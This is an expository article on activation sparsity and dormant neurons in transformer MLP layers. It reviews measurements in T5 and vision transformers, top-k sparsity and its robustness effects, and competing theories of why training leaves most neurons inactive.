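# Activation sparsity and dormant neurons in transformer MLP layers

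## MLP neurons and how their activity is counted

In many trained neural networks, most hidden units output zero or nearly zero on any one input. This property is called activation sparsity. In transformers, it appears in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers. A dormant neuron is a hidden unit whose activity stays close to zero, relative to the other units in its layer, across a whole body of text. A dead neuron always outputs zero. Engineers like sparsity because a computer can skip multiplications by zero. It also interests people who want to understand a model unit by unit, since a unit that is rarely active might stand for something specific.

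The idea of sparse activation is older than the transformer. Neuroscientists have evidence that only a small percentage of the brain's neurons fire at any moment. Li, You and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that this may be one reason brains use so little energy. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, count Glorot, Bordes and Bengio's *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) among the early work on artificial networks. A rectifier, now usually called ReLU, is a function that turns every negative number into exactly zero.

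### The MLP as a sum over neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through alternating attention and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

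The MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) count 8d² weights in each MLP layer and 4d² in each attention layer, where d is the length of the token's vector. The 8d² comes from two weight matrices of size d by 4d, since designers typically make the hidden part of the MLP four times as wide as the vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes this convention. In T5-Base, a Google language model, the vector has 768 numbers and each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units.

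Each of those hidden units is one MLP neuron. If x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

f(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Neuron i has two weight vectors, kᵢ and vᵢ. The dot product of kᵢ with x is the neuron's pre-activation, which is positive when x points roughly the same way as kᵢ and negative when x points away. The activation function σ turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies each neuron's vᵢ by its activation and adds the sum of the results to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues call the kᵢ vectors keys and the vᵢ vectors values because they view the layer as a memory, in which each key matches a pattern in the text and its value is what the layer adds when that pattern appears.

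When a neuron's activation is exactly zero, its term in the sum is a vector of zeros, so the residual stream is the same as it would be without the neuron. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) relies on this in its study of Meta's OPT models, where "activated" means non-zero. Some models, though not T5, also add a fixed bias vector to the layer's output, regardless of which neurons are active.

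The meaning of "neuron" varies across the literature. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), a study of a small transformer trained on Python code, uses the word for one dimension of the MLP layer's output vector. Counts of these dimensions are not comparable with counts of hidden units.

### Four activation functions and one example

Whether exact zeros occur at all depends on σ. Four functions matter here.

ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and replaces the rest with zero. Squared ReLU then squares the result. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) arrived at squared ReLU through an automated search over transformer designs and found it to be the most effective single change from that search. Squared ReLU grows much faster than ReLU for large inputs, but it is zero for exactly the same inputs.

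GELU and SiLU are smooth. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. They describe GELU as weighting an input by its size, whereas ReLU gates it by its sign. SiLU, also known as Swish, uses the logistic sigmoid as the weight: SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SiLU dips to about −0.28 near z = −1.28 and then climbs back towards zero as z becomes more negative. GELU has a similar, shallower dip. For ordinary inputs, neither function gives exactly zero unless the pre-activation is exactly zero, which almost never happens.

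Take a layer with just five neurons and suppose that some token gives them the pre-activations in the first column below.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | Squared ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| −3.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.28 |

Under ReLU, two of the five neurons are active and the other three contribute nothing, whereas under SiLU all five contribute. The SiLU output of the neuron at −1.2 is negative, and it scales that neuron's vector by a larger magnitude than the positive output of the neuron at 0.3 scales its own.

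### The gated form

Most current language models use a variant with a second factor. In a gated MLP, each neuron has two vectors that take a dot product with the input, gᵢ and uᵢ, besides the vector vᵢ that it adds to the output:

f(x) = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

The first factor is the gate, and the second is a linear function of the input. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried several choices of σ, including ReLU (ReGLU), GELU (GEGLU) and SiLU (SwiGLU). A gated layer has three weight matrices and an ungated layer has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons in the gated layers by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the number of weights and computation equal.

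Shazeer's results help explain how exact zeros became less common. He measured log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower scores mean better predictions. After full training, the plain ReLU layer scored 1.677. Smooth functions without a gate did no better, with GELU at 1.679 and SiLU at 1.683. Adding a gate to ReLU lowered the score to 1.645, close to SwiGLU's 1.636 and GEGLU's 1.633. Each score comes from a single training run, and the differences among the gated layers are small. Still, in this experiment most of the improvement came from the gate and very little from the smooth curve. Shazeer offered no explanation for why gating works.

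SwiGLU became the common version, used in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among others, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Some new models still produce exact zeros. Nvidia's Nemotron family uses squared ReLU, which, as So and colleagues observed, is equivalent to ReGLU when its two projections of the input are the same. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, 92.73% of the activations in the MLP layers of one of these models, Nemotron-H 8B, were exactly zero.

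### Rows and columns

The activation ratio of an MLP layer is the share of its neurons that are active on a token, averaged over all tokens in a sample of text. Activation sparsity is one minus that ratio. In the five-neuron example, the ReLU row has an activation ratio of 40% and a sparsity of 60%. On real text, Geva and colleagues found that a typical input to a 16-layer ReLU model activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, depending on the layer.

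A dead neuron is one that no token activates, so its column in the table has no marks. A low activation ratio does not imply that any neurons are dead. If four tokens each activate a different one of four neurons, every row is sparse (25% active) and no neuron is dead. If all four tokens instead activate the same three neurons, the activation ratio is 75%, which is not sparse, but the fourth neuron is dead.

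The activation ratio equals the average frequency with which the layer's neurons are active, because both are calculated from the same activations. It does not determine how much those frequencies vary between neurons. However, a large enough number of dead neurons forces a low ratio. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead, no more than 30% can be active on any token.

The low ratios Li and colleagues measured could, in principle, have come from a few neurons that were always on while the rest were always off, so they also measured how often each neuron was active. In the first layer of a trained T5-Base model, across 409,600 tokens, about 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, but none was dead. The least active neuron was active on about 0.001% of the tokens.

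That last figure is around four tokens in the whole sample. In a sample a hundred times smaller, the same neuron would very probably have shown no activity and been counted as dead. A neuron is therefore dead only with respect to a particular body of text, and the size and variety of that text should be reported with any count of dead neurons. Voita and colleagues used over 20 million tokens from sources as varied as Wikipedia, program code and court opinions, and still left open whether their dead neurons can never activate or only respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

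Dormancy is a looser standard, and it takes the size of activations into account. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined it for networks that learn by trial and error to play video games and control simulated bodies. They take a neuron's average absolute activation over a sample of inputs and divide it by the average of that same quantity across all neurons in the layer:

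sᵢ = mean |hᵢ(x)| ÷ (layer average of mean |hⱼ(x)|)

Here hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x. A neuron with a score of 1 is as active as the average neuron in its layer. A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold τ. With τ = 0, the dormant neurons are the dead ones, whose activation was zero on every input in the sample. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 in their first analyses and τ = 0.1 in most later experiments.

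A positive threshold can count a neuron as dormant even if it responds strongly to a few tokens. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token in a thousand and zero otherwise, so its average is 0.005. If the layer's average is 0.1, the neuron scores 0.05 and counts as dormant at τ = 0.1. This could happen in a language model, where a neuron might respond to a single uncommon word. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) criticises the score on other grounds, reporting that it becomes a poorer guide to which neurons need resetting in newer network designs, where activation values alone can mislead.

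### What counts as inactive without zeros

With ReLU or squared ReLU, a cell in the table can be marked active whenever its value is non-zero. With SiLU or GELU, nearly every value is non-zero, so the same rule would give an uninformative activation ratio of almost 100% for every model. Counting active neurons in these models requires choosing a magnitude below which a value is treated as inactive.

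The activation ratio depends on the rule for calling a neuron inactive, so equal sparsity figures for two models can mean different things. In the SiLU column of the example, if a neuron is inactive when its absolute activation is below 0.15, only the neuron at −3.0 is inactive and the activation ratio is 80%. Raising the cut-off to 0.2 lowers the ratio to 40%, the same as under ReLU, but the active neurons differ. ReLU leaves 2.0 and 0.3 active, whereas this rule keeps 2.0 and −1.2, because of the dip in SiLU's curve.

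A gated neuron's activity can be measured at its gate or at its output. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, note that a gated neuron outputs nothing if its second reading is zero, whatever the gate's value. The same holds approximately for small readings. A gate of 1.76 times a reading of 0.01 is less than 0.02, while a gate of −0.14 times a reading of 5 is −0.7. Ranking these two neurons by their gates would put them in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge a neuron by the length of the whole vector it adds to the output.

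*CSP-Atlas* describes an on/off mask over SwiGLU or GELU activations as an arbitrary cut through a dense distribution. That is fair when the cut-off is picked by eye, but less fair when researchers choose it by removing small contributions and measuring how much the model's output or accuracy suffers, as Zhang and colleagues and Szatkowski and colleagues do in different ways. In LLaMA-2 7B, a SwiGLU model, Zhang and colleagues could drop the weakest 70% of neuron outputs on each token and lose only about 1% of performance, so a model can have something close to sparsity without exact zeros. A sparsity percentage is meaningful only if the counting rule is stated, and this applies to ReLU models too. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) found that the activation ratio of a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters was 61% lower, in relative terms, when they discarded contributions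 too weak to matter as well as exact zeros.

### Two other kinds of sparsity

Weight pruning permanently removes weights from a model, while activation sparsity leaves them all in place and concerns which neurons matter for a given token. When that set of neurons changes with the input, researchers call it contextual sparsity. A mixture-of-experts model splits its MLP layers into large blocks called experts and uses a small trained router to send each token to only a few of them. Its designers build in this sparsity between blocks, whereas activation sparsity can emerge among individual neurons in an ordinary MLP.

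Neurons and experts differ partly in scale, and Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each neuron as the smallest possible expert. Neurons inside an expert can also be inactive. Nvidia's model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are used for any one token, and its experts use squared ReLU. The 3.2 billion includes the parameters of every neuron in the experts that the router picks, so any neurons at exactly zero inside those experts allow a reduction in computation beyond the reduction from routing.

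## The first broad measurements, in T5 and vision transformers

Papers on activation sparsity in transformers usually start from *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), in which Li and colleagues at Google Research measured sparsity in language and image models, at every layer and throughout training. They credit Zhang, Lin and colleagues with reporting it earlier, in *MoEfication* (2021).

### An earlier report from fine-tuned models

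Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied T5 models of four sizes, from 60 million to 3 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on tasks such as classifying a sentence's sentiment and answering questions about a passage. T5 uses ReLU, and they counted a neuron as active when its output was positive. In the 700-million-parameter T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons.

Larger models were sparser. In the 3-billion-parameter model, 80% of inputs activated less than 3% of the neurons, while in the smallest model 40% of inputs activated more than 3%. The researchers also trained a copy of the smallest model to imitate T5-Large. Its activity stayed close to the ordinary small model's, so in this comparison sparsity depended more on a model's size than on its teacher. BERT-Large was also sparse after they replaced its usual GELU with ReLU and briefly retrained it, with over 80%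 of inputs activating less than 10% of the neurons.

All these ratios are well below the 10% to 50% that Geva and colleagues found in a ReLU model trained on less text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues pointed out that about half the neurons are active in a model with random weights, and guessed that the earlier model had not made full use of its parameters.

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to save computation. They sorted each layer's neurons into blocks of 32 that tended to be active together, then trained a small network to choose which blocks to run on each input. The models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of the MLP parameters. In the smallest T5, the network chose some blocks on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. Because the study looked only at finished models, it could not show when in training the sparsity had appeared. They left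 explaining the sparsity to future work.

### From half the neurons to about 3%

Li and colleagues trained their own models and recorded the share of non-zero activations during training. Their language model was T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They trained it on C4, a large collection of cleaned web text, by hiding stretches of text and having the model fill them in. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps of 256 examples each, long enough for the trend to be clear.

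For images they used the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. They trained it on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images in 21,000 classes. ViT normally uses GELU, but they replaced it with ReLU so they could count exact zeros without choosing a cut-off. This lowered accuracy only slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58%. The main models were T5-Base and ViT-B/16, whose MLP layers also have 3,072 neurons each.

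At the start of training, about 50% of T5-Base's neurons were active on a given token, as expected from random weights, which produce roughly as many positive pre-activations as negative ones. The share dropped quickly and then stayed fairly stable. By the end of training, it averaged 2.7% across the 24 encoder and decoder layers, or about 83 of 3,072 neurons. It ranged from 1.1% (about 34 neurons) in the sparsest layer to 12.0% (about 369) in the densest.

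In their abstract, Li and colleagues report two other widely quoted averages, 3.0% for T5-Base and 6.3% for ViT-B/16. The 2.7% figure comes from the T5-Base run that they plot step by step, and was measured on its training data. They do not explain the difference between 2.7% and 3.0%, but it is too small to affect any of their conclusions.

The first few and last few layers were generally less sparse than the middle ones. Sparsity was nearly the same on held-out text as on training text. Neither training ViT on a smaller set of 1.3 million images nor fine-tuning T5 to answer questions made much difference. Sparsity persisted even when the researchers replaced the labels or the images with random ones, which led them to suspect that the training process itself caused it.

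Some other kinds of network were less sparse. In ResNets, an older family of convolutional image models, more than 10% of activations were non-zero in every layer. In MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, over half of the activations were non-zero in the layers that combine information across patches. Li and colleagues suggest that these layers, with 384 hidden units, may be too narrow to be sparse.

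In BERT, pre-activations were centred on zero at the start of training, but their average soon became negative. This happened with both GELU and ReLU, so the drift does not depend on ReLU's flat region. A network with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, had a different distribution of pre-activations, did not become sparse and was noticeably less accurate.

In later training runs, the share of active neurons also fell, but to different levels. Zhu and colleagues saw it drop from about 50% to 18% in a 162-million-parameter language model with squared ReLU. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several ordinary ReLU models as baselines and measured them on test data. Their image models agreed well with the Google results, with 8.7% of neurons active in ViT-Base and 3.9% in ViT-Large, which they trained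 on a different set of photographs. But their T5-Base had about 30% of its neurons active, roughly ten times the Google figure.

Both T5-Base runs lasted 100,000 steps, but their recipes differed. Peng and colleagues used a different optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), left out dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and used only part of C4. Their model also predicted text poorly, with a test loss of 4.88, whereas Shazeer's fully trained ReLU model scored 1.677 on a similar task of filling in missing text. The 30% may therefore reflect undertraining more than T5 itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had also found low activity in T5 models from separate training runs, which supports the Google result. Still, a ReLU transformer evidently does not reach 3% under every recipe.

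### Deeper and wider models

Larger T5 models were sparser in the Google study too. T5-Large has both more and wider layers than T5-Base, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of depth and width. Li and colleagues therefore took a standard T5 and changed one dimension at a time.

Depth had a less clear effect. In a model with 32 encoder layers, many of the middle layers had under 1% of their neurons active, and no layer in the shallower models was that sparse. The researchers described deeper models only as "arguably sparser".

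Wider layers were sparser in the sense that a smaller percentage of their neurons were active, but they had more active neurons in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of neurons are active in a layer of 3,000 and 1% in a layer of 12,000. The wider layer then uses 120 neurons on a token, while the narrower one uses 90. Skipping inactive neurons would save a larger fraction of the work in the wider layer, but more work would remain than in the narrower one.

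Szatkowski and colleagues later found a related tendency in modern gated models, where larger models can generally lose a larger share of their activations before accuracy drops.

### How the activity is spread over neurons

Li and colleagues ran a trained T5-Base on 800 passages of 512 tokens each and counted how often each neuron was active. They found no dead neurons. A few neurons were active about half the time, and 99% were active on more than 1% of tokens. They concluded that one cannot shrink the model by deleting idle neurons, because different tokens need different ones.

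The plot behind these figures covers only the first encoder layer. Li and colleagues state that the other layers look qualitatively similar, but the numbers cannot all carry over, because the first layers are among the denser ones. In a layer where the average neuron is active on 1.1% of tokens, a few frequently active neurons would account for much of that average, and most of the others would have to be active on well under 1% of tokens. The least active neurons in such a layer could easily never activate in a sample of this size. The evidence for an absence of dead neurons is therefore solid for the first encoder layer of this model but weaker elsewhere.

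It does not hold for transformers in general. Voita and colleagues found many dead neurons in some OPT models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which training included an L1 penalty, a term added to the loss that is proportional to the size of the activations. At the recommended penalty strength, over 30% of neurons were inactive for an entire training step of about a million tokens.

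### Setting the number of active neurons in advance

Natural sparsity is of limited use for saving computation because it holds only on average, with some tokens activating many more neurons than others, and is absent at the beginning of training. Li and colleagues addressed both problems by applying a top-k rule after the ReLU from the first training step. For every token, the rule keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

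T5 came close to the ordinary model's accuracy with k = 64, and ViT did so with k = 256. With k = 128, the 3-billion-parameter T5 lost around 0.3% in accuracy while using at most 0.8% of the 16,384 neurons in each layer. The ViT result is less impressive because an average of 6.3% of its neurons, or about 194, were already active, so a limit of 256 removes activations only where a token would have used more than usual. The limit of 64 is tighter for T5-Base, whose layers averaged about 83. Top-k did not noticeably slow learning in ViT, perhaps because ordinary training also leaves few neurons active after its early steps.

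The less expected benefit was robustness. Li and colleagues trained ViT on ImageNet-1k, the smaller image set, with k = 128, and compared it with the ordinary version. In some runs they replaced 40% or 80% of the training labels with random ones. In others they trained on clean data and added three kinds of noise to the test images. They also measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right. In an appendix they repeated some of the tests with an L1 penalty instead of top-k.

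| Test on ImageNet-1k | Ordinary ViT | Top-k, k = 128 | L1 penalty, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean data | 74.85% | 74.83% | 74.98% |
| Accuracy, 40% random labels | 59.44% | 62.13% | not reported |
| Accuracy, 80% random labels | 25.35% | 30.80% | not reported |
| Accuracy, Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% | 42.78% |
| Accuracy, impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% | 41.11% |
| Accuracy, shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% | 41.48% |
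| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% | 6.86% |

The top-k model's largest gain over the ordinary ViT came with 80% random labels. The ordinary ViT began to overfit after about 45,000 steps, with accuracy rising on the training set but falling on new images, while the top-k model kept improving to the end. On clean data, the two models had nearly the same accuracy. Each result is a single figure with no range, but the improvements are all in the same direction.

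It is less clear whether sparsity itself produces the robustness. The L1 penalty left 4.52% of neurons active, against 5.67% in the ordinary model, and did slightly better than top-k on every test they share. An L2 penalty, which weighs most heavily on large activations, left 4.43% active but helped less, with 40.48% accuracy under Gaussian noise, more than two points below L1. Li and colleagues infer that the benefit comes from suppressing small activations. A much stronger L1 penalty, which left only 1.60% of neurons active, did not help further and lowered accuracy on clean images to 73.21%.

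Setting k = 128 in the 11-billion-parameter T5 reduced the time to generate a token by only around 10%, on a single Google TPU chip handling one sequence at a time. This setting keeps about 0.2% of the 65,536 neurons in each MLP layer and removes nearly all the arithmetic in the layer's second weight matrix. One reason the gain was small is that the model still has to multiply the token's vector by the whole first matrix to find the largest activations. Attention also takes as long as before, and chips of this kind are designed for dense multiplication. Li and colleagues presented the result as a proof of concept. They proposed an approximate search for the neurons whose keys best match the token, which would avoid most of the first multiplication, but did not test its effect on accuracy.

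Zhang, Lin and colleagues had already avoided much of that computation by choosing blocks of neurons before running the layer. With a quarter of the neurons selected, their T5-Large ran about twice as fast on a CPU but only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU. *Spark Transformer* (2025) later combined a top-k rule with a low-compute predictor of which neurons to run, and kept about 8% of neurons active throughout its 480,000 training steps.

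## Why training makes most neurons inactive

A ReLU layer starts training with about half its neurons active on each token and usually ends with far fewer. Li and colleagues tested three possible explanations on the vision transformer, with a separate experiment for each. Good labels might sort the training examples into groups that each need only a few neurons. Natural images and text might have the same effect without labels, because they vary much less than their raw size would allow. Or the model might be so large that it can fit its training set with most of its neurons off.

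### Random labels, random images and endless data

One experiment replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels in ImageNet-21k with random ones. With up to 70% random labels, the layers became sparser, although they should have become denser if meaningful labels caused the sparsity. A second experiment replaced every image with random pixels, which have no structure for a model to compress. A third generated a new random image and label for every training example, so that a model of any size could not fit the data by memorising them.

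| Training data | Early layers | Later layers | Neurons active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | First five sparser | Other seven denser | Under 10% in every layer |
| Random images | First four sparser | Last few denser | Under 10% in every layer |
| Endless random images and labels | First four sparser | Fifth to eighth much denser | About 10% to 20% in the fifth to eighth |

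The first two results show that sparsity can arise without meaningful labels or natural images. In the third experiment, the middle layers stayed well below the initial 50% activation, so spare capacity cannot fully explain sparsity. But these layers were much denser than in ordinary training, so spare capacity may well contribute. All three experiments used images, so applying the conclusion to language models is plausible but remains an extrapolation.

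Li and colleagues also trained much smaller networks, with a single hidden layer of 32 to 131,072 neurons, on handwritten digits and on random data. With a fixed set of random examples, activity peaked at about the width where the network could just memorise them, and was lower in narrower and wider networks. With endless random data, accuracy stayed at chance and almost no neurons were active. This makes sense because when labels are unpredictable, the best answer is the same for every input, and a network can give it with its neurons off. In these networks, fitting data seems to keep neurons on, while something else turns them off. The vision transformer's middle layers do not fit this pattern, since they became denser on endless random data.

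### The first gradient step

Li and colleagues suggested that training itself makes most neurons inactive, and proved a small theorem in support. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. The gradient with respect to a quantity in the model is the rate at which the loss would rise if that quantity increased. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step against their gradient. If the gradient on a neuron's pre-activation is positive, the step tends to lower that pre-activation.

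Consider the last hidden layer of a network, with pre-activations pⱼ and output vectors vⱼ, so that the network's output is f(x) = Σⱼ σ(pⱼ) vⱼ. Let y be the target and let the loss be the squared error, ½‖f(x) − y‖². If neuron i is active, a small increase in pᵢ adds the same small multiple of vᵢ to the output. The gradient is therefore

∂loss/∂pᵢ = vᵢ · (f(x) − y)

Writing out f(x) splits this into three parts:

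∂loss/∂pᵢ = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ(pⱼ) (vⱼ · vᵢ) − vᵢ · y

Before training, the output vectors are random. They average to zero, have no correlation with each other and do not depend on the target. The second and third parts therefore average to zero, which leaves

E[∂loss/∂pᵢ] = pᵢ E‖vᵢ‖² > 0

For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of mean squared length 0.5 has an expected gradient of 1. Intuitively, an untrained network outputs noise, and each active neuron adds to it. Because a neuron's own contribution is part of the error, reducing its activation reduces the error on average. When a ReLU neuron is inactive on an input, its gradient on that input is zero, so training on that input doesn't push its activation back up.

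The argument also holds for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use to penalise a low probability on the correct answer. The error is then the predicted probabilities minus the target. An active neuron raises the probability of the answers its vector gives more weight to, so its vector again overlaps with the error on average.

This holds only at initialisation. After one step, the output vectors depend on the targets, so the third part no longer averages to zero and a useful neuron can be pushed upwards. The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer. Because the expected push is proportional to the activation, it fades as the activation approaches zero. The theorem gives the direction in which activations initially move, but no reason to expect 3% of neurons to stay active rather than 30%.

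*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from the last layer to earlier ones. For a given input, it treats everything after a hidden layer as one large random matrix. The vectors through which two neurons affect the output can now overlap, but their average overlap is never negative, so the second part of the gradient can only add to the push toward inactivity.

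They also explain how the push could carry pre-activations below zero. A layer that reads the output of a ReLU layer receives no negative inputs, so a positive gradient on its pre-activations lowers its weights. Lower weights reduce the pre-activations, and more neurons switch off. In a five-layer network, the weights drifted negative even when both inputs and targets were random numbers. The drift was weaker with GELU and SiLU, and larger learning rates (bigger training steps) made it faster. Across four kinds of network and six activation functions, typically 60% to 80% of pre-activations were negative. A very small language model with ReLU reached nearly 90% sparsity.

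It is uncertain how far this loop explains inactive neurons in transformers. The first layer of the five-layer network did not drift, because its inputs had not passed through an activation function. A transformer's MLP reads from the residual stream, which contains both negative and positive numbers, so its first weight matrix is in a similar position. Normalisation may also affect the loop, but the evidence is mixed. In Shvetsov and colleagues' tests, the exception was a ResNet with batch normalisation, which recentres pre-activations around zero. But Li and colleagues had removed batch normalisation from a ResNet and found that the sparsity of most layers changed little.

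### Noise from large training steps

The theorem concerns the average gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every step also contains noise. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) argues that this noise makes activity sparser.

With a large learning rate, the weights jump between the sides of a valley in the loss instead of settling at the bottom. The loss stops falling for a while, and the gradient noise stays strong because it grows with the loss. An example that leaves a ReLU neuron at zero contributes nothing to the gradient of that neuron's weights, so neurons that are active on more examples get more noise. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that noise of this form shrinks the quantities that scale it. If so, each neuron would end up active on about as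 few examples as the task allows.

The mathematics behind this comes from diagonal linear networks, toy models that multiply each input by two weights in turn and have no activation function. For ReLU networks it remains a conjecture, which Andriushchenko and colleagues tested on DenseNets, a family of convolutional image models. They counted the share of non-zero activations but treated neurons with nearly identical activity as one, so their figures are not ordinary activation ratios. Near the output, the share was typically 50% to 60% with small learning rates and 10% to 20% with larger ones. Networks that spent longer at a large learning rate had sparser features and lower test error, but the researchers leave open whether one caused the other.

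### Flat minima

A related family of theories attributes inactive neurons to training's preference for flat minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Many researchers think noisy training tends to escape sharp minima and stay in flat ones. Inactive neurons help make a minimum flat because, when a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is well below zero, a small change to its incoming weights leaves its output at zero.

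One way to test the connection is to seek flatness deliberately, using a training method such as sharpness-aware minimisation. Andriushchenko, Bahri and Mobahi (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, found that this method removed a significant number of activations entirely in a two-layer network. They confirmed that the same can happen in deep networks, but warned that the mechanism may be more complex in models with attention and skip connections, such as transformers.

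Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that ordinary training is enough to make most neurons inactive. Noise keeps changing the weights of the early layers, which shifts the inputs to later layers, so the later layers have to tolerate these shifts. A neuron on a flat stretch of its activation function passes none of the shift on, because the function's slope there is zero. On this account, training favours zero slopes, and it produces zero activations only because ReLU's slope and output are zero for the same inputs. The theory assumes that training prefers flat minima. Its formal results cover plain MLPs with layer normalisation, and extend to transformers only if training adds noise to the weights, as dropout does.

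This leads to a prediction that does not follow from the gradient theorem, which is that neurons should gather on the flat stretch of the activation function even if its value there is not zero. In 2026 Peng and colleagues trained vision transformers with four such functions, moving the flat stretch up or down and left or right by 1.6. In most MLP layers, at least 70% of the slopes became zero while at least 70% of the activations did not. If training had a general tendency to shrink activations, the pre-activations would have moved away from the flat stretch.

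The test is clever but somewhat biased, because the researchers strengthened the effect by choosing functions that become steeper away from the flat stretch and by adding extra bias terms to the model. A simpler possible explanation is that neurons collect on the flat stretch because they receive no gradient from inputs that put them there, which makes it hard for training to move them away.

The same paper contains an exact formula for the number of active neurons. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation of neuron i. On one token, the gradient for the neuron's key kᵢ is gᵢx if the neuron is active and zero if it is not, so its squared length is gᵢ²‖x‖² or zero. Adding this up over the layer and averaging over the data gives a total, G, and therefore

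average number of active neurons = G ÷ (average of gᵢ²‖x‖² over active neurons)

If G is 12 and the average active neuron accounts for 4 of it, three neurons are active. For cross-entropy loss, G equals a measure of curvature that Peng and colleagues call augmented flatness. Lower values mean greater flatness. All tokens in a transformer share the same keys, so for transformers they calculate G as if each token had its own copy of the keys.

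The formula is an identity that holds for any ReLU network at any moment, so it explains sparsity only if we know why its terms change. In vision transformers, G rose during training, so by this measure the models became sharper. Activity fell because the denominator rose faster than G. This result fits poorly with a theory of flat minima, at least in its simplest form, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why the terms behave this way.

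The formula did prove useful for changing sparsity. Late in training on ImageNet-1k, the vision transformer's activations became denser again, which Peng and colleagues attribute to normalisation layers shrinking the MLP inputs. They set a minimum scale for those layers, changed the activation function and added biases. Together, these changes reduced the share of active neurons on test images from 8.7% to 5.5%, while accuracy fell from 77.35% to 76.77%.

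Sparsity that comes from flatness is not always desirable. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao et al., 2025) studies two-layer networks trained by gradient descent without batch noise. With learning rate η, this method is stable only at minima where the steepest curvature is at most 2/η, so larger learning rates require flatter minima. But a neuron that is active on only a few examples adds little to the average curvature, even if its weights are very large. When inputs have many dimensions, a direction that isolates a few examples is easy to find, so the network can use such neurons to fit the examples a few at a time.

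In one of their experiments, a network trained this way with a large learning rate had a mean squared error of about 1.105. Adding a penalty on large weights prevented the problem and reduced the error to about 0.055. Li and colleagues trained their vision transformers with weight decay, which is such a penalty, so those models do not necessarily have the same problem.

### Telling the explanations apart

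Larger learning rates produced sparser activations in the two-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained. Every theory here predicts this, so the result doesn't help us choose between them. Larger steps speed up the negative drift, strengthen the noise and rule out sharper minima.

The timing of the sparsity is more informative. The gradient push should be strongest in the first steps, which fits the quick fall and later leveling off of T5's activity. But this argument assumes random weights, so it cannot explain why neurons stay off for the rest of training, after the weights have changed substantially. Noise or a preference for flat solutions could explain that. The theories are compatible if the early push creates most of the sparsity and a later preference for flat, stable solutions maintains it.

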